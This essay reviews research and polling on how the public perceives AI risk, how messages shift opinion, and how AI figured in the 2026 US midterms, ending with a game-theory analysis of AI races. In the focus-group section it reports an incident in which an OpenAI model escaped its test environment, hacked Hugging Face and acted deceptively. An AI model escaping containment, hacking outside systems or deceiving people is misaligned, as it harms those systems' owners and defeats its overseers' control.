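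The result for experts is even weaker, because it depends on two people out of ten lowering their estimates. Attendees also rated their own expertise, and they did so after the event, when an hour of discussion might have changed how much they thought they knew.

### Alarming articles and human-like wording

Reading about AI can also change people's views in a single sitting. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested a common complaint, made by critics such as Emily Bender, that words like "hallucination" mislead the public by making software sound like a person. Between January and May 2026, the researchers paid American adults to answer questions about AI before and after reading several pages of articles. They kept the 815 people who passed a reading test.

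Four groups each read a neutral article about either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests what to watch or buy. For each subject, one group's article described the systems in human terms and the other's did not. One article that used human terms included the claim that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other version used the phrase "the mechanisms behind them".

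The wording made little difference. The researchers examined 13 outcomes, including whether AI would replace doctors and whether people might lose control of it. When they combined the two subjects, the evidence favoured no difference between the wordings on 12 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other, how AI will compare with human teachers. Two earlier studies had also found no overall effect of similar wording on how people judge AI products. Years of reading that AI thinks and wants things could still have an effect that wouldn't show up in one session.

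"Digital brain" and "pattern-finding process" differ in what they claim about AI as well as in tone, so these results don't show that the two descriptions are interchangeable. The results do suggest that campaigners on either side could spend less time criticizing each other's choice of verbs.

A fifth group of 97 people read a packet the researchers called "Doomsday", which contained excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms. One passage included a warning that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, readers viewed AI's effect on society less favourably and were less confident that testing could make AI safe.

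The researchers reported the strength of this evidence as Bayes factors. A factor of 10 means the data are ten times as likely if there was a change as if there was none. The factor was about 147,000 for AI's effect on society and 37 for safety testing. For a group of 97, these factors imply average shifts of roughly 0.6 and 0.35 standard deviations, though they don't measure the size of a change directly. By the usual conventions in psychology, the first shift is moderate and the second fairly small.

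The evidence favoured little or no change in how much readers blamed users and developers for harm caused by AI, or in whether they expected AI to replace human workers. It was inconclusive about changes in their views on losing control of AI, one of the campaigners' main fears.

The apparent loss of faith in safety testing may be due to the questions rather than the reading. To avoid repetition, the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, and everyone received the two sets in the same order. If the second set invited more pessimistic answers, opinion would seem to have changed when it had not. The analysis of the Doomsday group had no control group that could have revealed this. The result for AI's effect on society is more reliable because the researchers measured it with a single question.

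Participants also described a picture of someone talking to a chatbot. After reading the Doomsday packet, they described the chatbot in more human terms than before. The paper calls this strong evidence, but it reports a Bayes factor of only 2.7, which most researchers would consider weak. If the effect is real, alarming articles can make people picture AI as more human, even when they are written to explain a technical danger.

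### Messages that made people less afraid

The FrameWorks Institute hoped its messages would lead people to pay more attention to bias and less to the idea of AI taking over. After a pilot survey of definitions, it ran three larger experiments with 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023. Participants either read a short message for at least 30 seconds or went straight to the questions. ChatGPT was released partway through this period, so the results describe a public with little experience of chatbots.

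The effects the institute charted were small, between about 2 and 7 percent. Two messages about the people who choose the data, design the software and interpret its results reduced agreement that AI doesn't need humans by 4.4 and 6.2 percent compared with the control group. Belief that biased generative AI causes harm rose by only 1.75 percent with a message describing AI as an echo of society's biases, and by 6.5 percent when the message also mentioned people in power.

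The institute tested 32 messages, so some may have seemed effective by chance. Even if none affected a particular belief, one or two would be expected to pass the usual test of statistical significance. The institute also asked about policies, such as compulsory audits of training data and a federal department for AI. But it charts only the results on beliefs, which don't show whether people who learned more about bias wanted more regulation.

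The FrameWorks Institute reports that some participants in its interviews and focus groups began by arguing that AI thinks for itself and could one day take over. They seemed reassured when they read that AI is not conscious. The institute considers this reassurance a success because it leaves people free to think about what they can control.

What they learned doesn't justify their relief, because an AI system can be dangerous without being conscious. The Harvard audience also heard an explanation of AI, but became more worried. Whether an explanation frightens or calms people evidently depends a lot on which facts the explainer chooses.

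### Knowing more, worrying more and wanting different policies

People who talk about raising awareness of AI often fail to distinguish three outcomes: knowing more, worrying more and wanting different policies. The last is the hardest to measure, because people have to say what they want a government to do, preferably after hearing what it would cost. Soares's audience clearly became more worried. Its answers about a "global priority" came closer to measuring support for policy, but a person can agree with that phrase and still oppose every proposed law.

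An experiment in May 2024 measured both worry about AI and views on AI policy. All of the roughly 3,000 American participants read a one-sentence definition of AI. Some then read a mock news article of just over 400 words about AI's benefits or risks in areas such as jobs, health care, public safety and education. On seven-point scales, the article about risks made people's expectations of AI's effects 0.80 points more negative. It lowered support for further AI development by 0.67 points but raised support for federal regulation by only 0.21. The article about benefits improved expectations by 0.40 points and had no significant effect on support for regulation.

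The groups were not perfectly comparable. The researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read, so they could not apply this filter to it. The groups that read an article may therefore have contained a larger share of patient people, who might also have different opinions about AI.

A second experiment found a similar gap between worry and policy. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave most of their 2,142 American participants a text about AI and the environment. The positive version described how AI can save energy, and the negative version described how much energy AI uses. Participants then answered questions on scales from −100 to 100. The table shows how much each version changed their answers compared with a control group.

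| What people thought about | Positive text | Negative text |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Stricter environmental regulation of AI companies | −4.2 | +5.4 |
| Subsidies for AI-controlled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |

According to the paper's summary, positive messages lowered support for regulation, but the combined drop of 4.2 points was not statistically significant. Only the version from a news outlet produced a significant drop, of 6.0 points. The positive text clearly increased support for subsidies, but it discussed energy savings in buildings, so the subsidy was close to what people had just read about.

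In both experiments, bad news changed people's support for regulation much less than their expectations of AI, about a quarter as much in the first and less than a fifth as much in the second. One reason may be that most people already favoured regulation. Another is that the same fact can support different policies. Someone who learns that AI uses a lot of electricity may want to limit data centres or to build more power stations.

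The environmental texts also affected views on other subjects. People who read about energy use were 10.5 points more pessimistic about what AI would do to humanity. Those who read about energy savings became more willing to pay for a chatbot subscription. Participants seem to have treated very different AI technologies as one thing, so a message about one can easily change opinions of the rest.

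Self-rated knowledge is a poor measure of learning. Every version of the text lowered participants' ratings of how well informed they were about AI and the environment by 4 to 5 points on a 100-point scale. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that people may not have reconciled AI's energy use with the energy it can save. Someone who discovers a complication may feel less informed despite knowing more. At Harvard, people became more confident, but that doesn't show that they learned more.

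It made almost no difference whether the text came from a scientist or a journalist. Both usually claim to be neutral, and the experiment didn't include an AI company's salesman or a campaigner against AI, so the result is consistent with the evidence that people judge a source by its interests.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Many critics of existential risk campaigns think the campaigns do damage even if they succeed. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, called on people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". On this view, a voter who is thinking about extinction has less concern left for biased software or fake nude pictures.

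*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this claim with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Each group read five headlines with short introductions about either existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, except for a control group, which read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

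Headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. The increase was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they led people to rate AI as slightly more capable of causing those harms. In every group of the third experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

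One result from the second experiment points the other way. People who had read about existential risk expected immediate harms to be less serious, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, though this difference fell just short of significance after a correction for the large number of hypotheses. When the researchers repeated the question with a larger group in the third experiment, the difference disappeared. Reading about extinction could still distract people from other concerns in some conditions, but if it normally did, these experiments should have found the effect more clearly.

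Critics can reply that the experiments looked for distraction in individuals when they should have looked in institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts that the findings weigh against distraction in individuals but says they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible.

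This is a good reply because a survey respondent can give every risk ten out of ten, while a legislative committee with time for six hearings can't hold six on extinction and six on biased hiring software. A foundation that pays for research on one has less money for the other. But alarm about AI might persuade the committee to hold enough hearings for both. Researchers would have to track budgets, staff and parliamentary agendas over several years to settle the matter. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes herself claims only that talk of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

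The FrameWorks Institute reports that examples of biased software shifted its focus groups' attention away from AI as an existential threat. Only 36 people took part, so this is weak evidence, but the institute recommends using such examples partly because of this effect. People who object that talk of extinction draws attention away from bias have reason to check for the reverse effect too. Some campaigners who fear extinction also doubt that they should lead with it, because they think it fails to mobilise people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that such messages have not produced sustained mobilisation.

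### Briefings that give both sides

People's reactions to a one-sided article are a poor guide to what they would want if they understood AI, since they would eventually hear the other side. Deliberative exercises are a better guide. In a deliberative poll, a varied group of people read a briefing, discuss it in small groups and question experts, and the organisers survey them before and after. A citizens' assembly is usually smaller and writes its own proposals.

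The most rigorous of these exercises include control groups. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one that the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab held in October 2025. The lab compared 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado with 273 other Americans and 67 other Coloradans who did not deliberate. Participants discussed a Colorado law on software that helps decide matters such as who gets a job or a home. Their views on such software offer little guidance on how to handle a frontier model that might escape control.

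The lab had already used a similar design on a larger scale. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) describes a forum on AI chatbots with 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and a control group of 1,108. Meta partnered on that forum, and Microsoft and DoorDash have joined a later one on AI agents, also run by the lab. Companies can offer practical knowledge, but they also have an interest in what the briefings leave out.

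A briefing is cheaper to deliver inside an ordinary survey. The Program for Public Consultation (2025) used a questionnaire that told respondents about AI's uses and expected benefits. The University of Maryland, where the programme is based, reports that 78 percent favoured letting the government audit AI programs already in use and make companies fix any problems. Republicans were as supportive as Democrats. The figure had hardly changed from 77 percent in 2024, after a year of news about AI. These surveys measure what people say they want after a briefing, but they can't show the briefing's effect because every respondent received one.

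In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland met for four days over two weekends in a citizens' assembly on AI. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers had written to 7,000 randomly chosen people. Of the 734 who completed a survey, 177 were willing and available to attend, and the organisers drew the assembly from them. They adjusted the draw to bring the group closer to the region's population, but they could only choose from people willing to spend two weekends on AI.

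By the end, participants reported a more favourable view of AI than before, but they still wanted firm rules for it. They summed up their attitude as "AI, good servant, bad master". Many of their 20 proposals would give the state a larger role. The proposals included a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit AI's users and providers, and a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses.

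The assembly doesn't show that deliberation created this wish for rules, because 70 percent of respondents to the survey beforehand already wanted the authorities to regulate AI strictly. The EPFL AI Center asked participants at the end how their attitudes had changed but reports no comparable figures for their policy preferences before and after. The assembly also had no control group, and its host was a centre for AI research, although participants rated the host's neutrality highly. The four days probably did more to turn a general wish into particular measures, since the assembly had to decide who would write the rules and who would pay.

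The assembly also had to choose its subjects. In the earlier survey, 63 percent of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. In their opening statement, the participants call for limits on AI's power to make decisions by itself, but none of their 20 proposals deals specifically with losing control of advanced AI. The opening expert talk covered AI's history, how it works, the resources it needs, open models and Swiss projects. The 40 participants might have written different proposals if they had heard a different talk on the first morning.

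## From public worry to political demand

Very few voters will spend four days discussing AI, as the Swiss assembly did, so politicians learn what everyone else thinks mainly from polls and elections. The polls of late 2026 leave little doubt that Americans are worried. In October the Los Angeles Times reported a survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64 percent of US adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right, and 8 percent said it was too slow. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

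### How worried people are

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent surveys of randomly chosen respondents. The questions differed, but every survey found more people with a negative view of AI than a positive one. In Pew's survey, 52 percent were more concerned than excited and 9 percent more excited than concerned.

Most of this worry dates from 2023 or earlier. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports that 37 percent of Americans were concerned in 2021, 38 percent in 2022 and 52 percent in 2023. The share then stayed between 50 and 52 percent until June 2026, through three years of expert warnings. The wish to slow AI down is just as old. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported in 2023 that 72 percent of voters wanted slower development and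 8 percent wanted faster.

According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64 percent in 2024 to 71 percent in 2026. For the first time, most adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares surveys of about 1,300 US adults from February–March and June–July 2026, with 1,241 people taking part in both. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49 to 61 percent, while broader views of AI changed little. The share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65 to 68 percent, and the share who expected AI to be bad for the country fell from 42 to 39 percent. Both changes were small enough to be due to chance.

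Even some people who are optimistic about AI want it regulated. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) found that 43 percent of the few who expected AI to be very good for the country said the government had done too little. So did 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans.

In a 32-country Ipsos survey published in 2026, people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America were more nervous. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes a similar pattern that the polling company Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West," in which people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tend to fear more for the future. Something about wealthy countries other than their AI use probably explains the pattern, because in the second Annenberg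 survey, 54 percent of Americans who had not used AI in the past month expected it to be bad for the country, compared with 29 percent of heavy users.

### How much the wording matters

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows that support for AI regulation can vary considerably with the question asked. The institute campaigns for stricter rules on AI, although it describes its research as independent. In June 2026 it asked 1,007 likely voters eight questions about federal oversight, and support ranged from 59 to 78 percent. Support was highest when voters chose between mandatory safety standards and no regulation at all, and lowest when they were asked about national security testing without being offered an alternative. The questions differed in the policies they described as well as in their wording, so the range doesn't measure the effect of wording alone.

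A pair of questions about data centres isolates the effect better, because the proposed ban was identical in both. The ban was chosen by 57 percent of respondents when the alternative was a local data centre with no special rules for AI, and by 38 percent when the alternative came with safety rules and help for workers. Campaigners for a ban and data centre developers could each quote one of these figures as proof that the public is on their side.

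Two polls on human extinction differ even more. Roser cites a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll in which 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that AI "could potentially threaten human survival". A month later, in the poll reported by The Pulse of NH, 33 percent said there was a high risk of extinction from AI. These results can be compatible, since a person may be somewhat concerned about something that seems unlikely. Many more respondents in the October poll saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers (73 percent) or eliminating many jobs (65 percent).

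Offering a "not sure" option appears to have little effect on the share of people who say AI is advancing too quickly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) included the option, and 16 percent chose it. Still, 63 percent said "too quickly," almost the same as in the Associated Press poll, which reported no "not sure" group. Fewer people in the Pew survey said the pace was about right, so the option seems to have attracted mainly those who were not worried.

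Poll results also depend on how pollsters find their respondents. The AI Policy Institute used online panels that anyone can join, the kind Roser excluded as unreliable. It found that concern rose with age, from 41 percent of voters under 35 to 73 percent of those 65 and over. But in the Associated Press poll, people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60. The institute's results for young voters deserve little trust, although its overall majorities resemble those in other polls.

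### Why agreement can have little effect

A politician can ignore a majority that doesn't vote on the issue. Suppose 70 of every 100 voters favour a law on AI and 10 oppose it, but only one supporter and two opponents care enough to change their votes over it. A legislator who backs the law gains one vote and loses two. Lobbyists make this worse, because they follow a bill's details when most voters do not. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that elites and institutions largely decide policy on low-salience issues.

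American policy in 2025 partly fits this account. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* reports that in May more than 70 percent of likely voters wanted state and federal regulators to be involved in AI policy. President Trump still signed an order against state AI laws in December. In July, however, the Senate had voted 99–1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing such laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Midterms Could Change the Politics of AI* (2026). Few voters probably followed that vote, but state officials of both parties had lobbied against the ban. Organised opposition can therefore protect a popular policy even when the public is paying little attention.

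Broad agreement can also hide disagreement about what to do. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* found in December 2025 that eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach. Voters were divided over who should oversee AI, with 28 percent choosing the technology industry, 26 percent state governments and 24 percent Congress. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI down, but most also wanted the United States to develop it faster than China. A government would find it hard to do both unless China slowed down too.

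### How AI became a campaign issue

No pollster seems to have ranked AI against other issues with the same question throughout 2025 and 2026, so the evidence for its rising salience comes from different kinds of sources. Its salience was low in June 2025, when the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that people ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

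Candidates then began to connect AI with problems that voters already cared about. *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) describes Democrats winning local elections in November 2025 after demanding that companies pay more for their data centres' energy. By February 2026, a growing number of Democrats had made AI regulation central to their campaigns, according to *Democrats run on AI policy in 2026 campaigns* (Axios, 2026). An analyst quoted in *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* (GZERO Media, 2026) still expected AI to be "background music" that amplified anxiety about the economy. In June, *Data centres to deepfakes* (Birnbaum and Allison, 2026) reported that voters increasingly blamed AI for their electricity bills.

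Just before the November election, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) said that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues deciding their votes. Yet an NBC exit poll, cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), found that more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice.

Both can be true, because a voter can say that five issues weighed heavily and still decide mainly on one of them. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, which people may oppose because of noise or electricity prices. AI clearly became more salient between mid-2025 and the election, but the evidence doesn't show that it overtook the cost of living.

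### A ranking of eighteen messages

If salience is the obstacle, campaigners need to know which messages make people want to act. On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall, and lowest or second lowest in most demographic groups.

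They used a method called maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, chosen at random, and the person picked the most and the least compelling. This forces people to choose, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they can call everything important. In total, each message appeared about 3,500 times. A simple way to score the answers is:

score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) ÷ times shown

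A message shown 3,500 times that people chose as most compelling 1,200 times and least compelling 700 times would score about 0.14. Every question produces one "most" and one "least", so the totals for each are equal across all messages. If some messages score above zero, others must score below it, even if all of them are good.

The result therefore ranks the messages but doesn't show that those about existential risk fail. Suppose a message about jobs would persuade 40 people in 100 to sign a petition and one about extinction would persuade 30. The extinction message would rank second but still be very effective. If the figures were 4 and 1, the order would be the same, but both messages would be weak. The test can't distinguish these cases because it had no control group and didn't ask participants to do anything afterwards.

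Average scores can also hide a small, committed group. If one person in ten found a message about extinction overwhelmingly persuasive and everyone else disliked it, it would rank near the bottom, but a campaign looking for volunteers might still want to use it.

Because each theme had only three messages, one weak message can also lower a theme's average substantially. Mental health scored poorly largely because of one message about an AI therapist making someone doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average was about zero.

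Even jobs, the winning theme, may be hard to turn into political action. People in focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain. Someone who responds to a message about jobs by signing up for a course has taken the message seriously but hasn't put any pressure on a government.

### Why extinction ranked last

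Trippenbach and colleagues propose three psychological reasons: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. The researchers acknowledge that they inferred these reasons from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence that the reasons apply to AI.

The first explanation relies on terror management theory, which holds that people who are reminded of death become defensive and cling to their existing beliefs. The theory is uncertain because a large replication project, Many Labs 4, failed to reproduce one of its classic findings. It also fits the test poorly. People in the focus groups repeatedly mentioned teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots, yet the children theme did well. The mention of death alone therefore does not explain why messages about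 extinction put people off.

Most Americans already think AI is moving too fast, so failing to notice its speed can hardly be the main reason they don't act. People do misjudge exponential growth, though. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, AI that can handle one-hour tasks today could handle tasks of about 380 hours in five years. Someone who expected it to gain an hour every seven months would predict fewer than ten hours. This error could make a scenario like *AI 2027* seem absurd.

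The third explanation is the most plausible, because jobs and children are part of everyday life. Still, people don't seem to be thinking only of themselves. Messages about children were the second choice of people without children, and people aged 65 and over, many of them retired, responded strongly to messages about jobs.

A simpler explanation is that people consider extinction less likely than losing jobs. The October 2026 poll found this, and Trippenbach and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the public considered catastrophe unlikely. If this is the main reason, a convincing example might help campaigners more than avoiding the subject.

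### Present harms before future ones

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) offers some evidence of this. The message-testing company held two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women, who recorded their reactions as they listened. The script began with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved to catastrophic risks and finally to possible laws.

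In July, the case for worrying about catastrophe rested on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with a real incident in which an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked the AI company Hugging Face and others, and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the danger no longer seemed implausible to them.

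This result makes it less likely that most people are psychologically unable to engage with the largest risks, a possibility that Trippenbach and colleagues raise. Their messages were also a year older, from a time when campaigners had fewer real incidents to cite.

But the focus groups are weak evidence. Engagious doesn't say how many people took part or who paid for the work. Between the two rounds, it also replaced an argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, and added an acknowledgement that the risks sound like science fiction. Any of these changes could have helped. No group heard about the incident without first hearing about present problems, so the tests can't show that the order matters. Engagious also tested a script for the other side and found it full of weak arguments, but a better script might have won back some of the participants.

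In the first round, participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The August script included government testing, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Conservatives were more open to specific measures like these than to "more regulation" in general. Campaigners may not need to convince people that AI could end humanity before asking them to support a law regulating AI.

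### What people say and what they sign

Focus groups and message tests measure what people say. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, also gave people a chance to act. In October and early November 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They randomly assigned some to read an invented politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation, while a control group read none. Everyone could then choose one of three petitions to support, or none, and follow a link to sign it on Change.org.

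| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Said they would sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No significant change |

The table shows differences from the control group, in which 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 percent said they would sign. The pessimistic statement, which predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, made people more likely to want government action but no more willing to sign. A follow-up survey about two months later found no remaining effect on policy views.

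About 43 percent of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, and about 3 percent did. The polling company allowed the petition link only at the end of the survey, so some people probably lost interest before they reached it. Battiston and colleagues could not match signatures to the statements people had read, so they don't know whether any statement changed the number who signed.

The paper's subtitle says that politicising AI reduces its potential to mobilise people. The study found this effect in what readers of the optimistic and balanced statements said they would do, but not among readers of the pessimistic statement, which is the closest to a campaigner's message. None of the statements was about extinction, and a warning from a politician may have a different effect than one from a scientist or a friend.

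The experiment is also relevant to Harris's belief that clarity comes before action. Only 24 percent of the control group knew that language models work by prediction, yet 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. The statements' effects also did not differ significantly between people who knew more about AI and people who knew less. People can evidently demand action on AI without understanding it, though they may then find it harder to judge which laws would be useful.

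### The 2026 midterms as a test

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won large majorities in both houses of Congress. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, calls AI a newly prominent issue on which candidates of both parties campaigned. They talked about job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, much the same subjects that did well in the Seismic Foundation's test. The firm also says many factors seem to have driven the results.

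*Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes how Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Sherrod Brown in Ohio used voters' unease about data centres to defeat Republicans. But Democrats did well across the country that day, so these wins are evidence that the issue helped only if similar Democrats who ignored it did worse. The newsletter Transformer concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

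Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, had looked like a direct test of AI safety as a cause. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* (2025) had asked whether the industry's money would defeat him or whether he would find valuable grassroots support. He lost his primary. A single race with several strong candidates doesn't prove much, but it shows that being well known for AI safety was not enough to win.

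Campaign spending is no better a guide, because a group can improve its record by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. Transformer judged that the industry's groups did poorly and groups favouring safety rules did well. Miller and colleagues report that both sides backed winners in the primaries and then largely withdrew from direct support in the general election. An analysis by The Intercept, cited by HR NEWS, found that the two largest networks of AI campaign groups spent $50.7 million on the primaries but put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races.

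The ballot measures on data centres are the clearest evidence of political demand, because people voted on the question itself. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) accepts that restrictions won the vast majority of votes, but notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that some only changed zoning or approval rules. The institute is a libertarian think tank that opposes a national ban, but it is right that a vote for stricter zoning is not a vote to stop AI. Such a vote still shows that people will act against something they expect to see from their homes, as the rise in opposition between the two Annenberg surveys suggested.

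Even if AI decided few races, politicians may believe it mattered more and act on that belief in office. Before the vote, Blair Levin, a former government telecoms official, told Broadband Breakfast that a win for Brown and a defeat for the governor of Texas could convince "everybody else in the political business" that the revolt against AI was real. Both happened. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) is now tracking the investigations that Democrats have promised, on subjects from AI companies to chip exports.

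### Whether nearer worries lead to broader laws

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to start with harms people already care about and use public pressure over them to win rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. The death of a teenager who confided in a chatbot, for example, could lead to compulsory safety tests, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. Regulators could later apply the same tools to more dangerous systems. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that the pressure might instead produce only age limits or symbolic bans, which could calm the public without giving governments any new ability to supervise AI.

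How much a law does about the larger danger depends on what it requires.

| Measure | Nearer worry | Effect on the risk of losing control of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Age limits for companion chatbots | Children's safety | None on models for adults or for use inside companies |
| Local bans on data centres | Electricity bills | Small if companies build elsewhere |
| Retraining for workers | Jobs | None |
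| Safety tests before release | Harm to users | Useful if they cover hacking and deception, but they miss unreleased models |
| Compulsory incident reports | Hacking and fraud | Early warning, but no power to stop anything |

The most popular worries do not necessarily lead to the most useful rules. Jobs came first in the message test, but the usual remedies for unemployment would not stop a model from escaping. Worries about children lead more naturally to product testing, and worries about hacking even more so.

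According to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026), children's online safety and chip export controls are likely to have the best chance in the new Congress because both have bipartisan support. Broader bills could still pass, but they face a possible presidential veto and most would need 60 votes in the Senate. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed enforceable standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. If Congress added such rules to a popular children's safety bill, the public's more immediate worries would help pass them. But legislators could also pass the children's rules alone and tell voters that they had dealt with AI.

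Trippenbach and colleagues compare this route with environmental policy, in which separate concerns about air, wildlife and energy grew into one lasting agenda. A closer precedent is the US Clean Air Act of 1970, which Congress passed largely because of smog and other pollution that people could see and smell. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that the law covered greenhouse gases, which gave the government a way to regulate emissions that few voters had been thinking about in 1970. That took 37 years, and people who expect AI to improve itself within a few years think they have far less time.

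## Whether shared knowledge of a danger can slow a race

Even a strong American law on AI would not bind developers in China, and a company that slows down cannot be sure that its competitors will follow. In his TED talk, Harris says that many people consider the AI race inevitable and that this belief is self-fulfilling, because developers who expect others to race see no point in holding back. He expects common knowledge of the danger to break this cycle. Speaking for the Center for Humane Technology on *Democracy Now!* in October 2026, he said the race changes when "the fear of all of us losing" becomes bigger than each side's fear of losing to the other.

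### The race in numbers

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, can show when this argument works. For example, two AI developers might each have to decide whether to race or hold back. The numbers below are invented scores for how good each result is for the developer making the choice.

| Developer's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
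| Hold back | 3 | 1 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |

A developer that races alone gets 4 because it gains a lead, while the one left behind gets 1. Racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, since it yields 4 rather than 3 if the rival holds back and 2 rather than 1 if the rival races. Both developers therefore race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. In this prisoner's dilemma, a developer's beliefs about its rival make no difference, because even one that is certain its rival will hold back does better by racing.

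Now suppose racing also endangers both developers, for example because it could produce an AI system that nobody can control. Each developer's expected loss, the size of the harm multiplied by its probability, is 1.5 if one of them races and 2 if both do. Subtracting these losses gives a different table.

| Developer's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | −0.5 |
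| Race | 2.5 | 0 |

Holding back is now better if the rival holds back (3 against 2.5), but racing is still better if the rival races (0 against −0.5). Game theorists call this an assurance game. If *p* is the probability that the rival will hold back, holding back is worth 3*p* − 0.5(1 − *p*) on average and racing is worth 2.5*p*, so holding back is better when *p* is more than one half. With these numbers Harris is right. Two developers who both understand the danger may race only because each expects the other to, and they could stop if their expectations changed.

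Developers may race even when one or both of them see the danger. If only the first developer sees it, the second still goes by the original table and races. The first can work this out, so it races too. Both also race if each sees the danger but doesn't know that the other does. Even if the first developer learns that its rival understands the danger, the rival may not know that the first understands it. In that case, the rival will expect the first to race and will race in response. Harris therefore wants common knowledge of the danger, not just better information.

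Common knowledge doesn't help if the danger is too small. Suppose the loss is 0.5 when one developer races and 1 when both do. Racing against a rival that holds back is then worth 3.5, compared with 3 for holding back too. Racing against a rival that races is worth 1, compared with 0.5 for holding back. Racing is better in both cases, as in the original dilemma, so both developers will race with full knowledge of the danger. An executive who thinks a catastrophe is possible but unlikely may be in this position.

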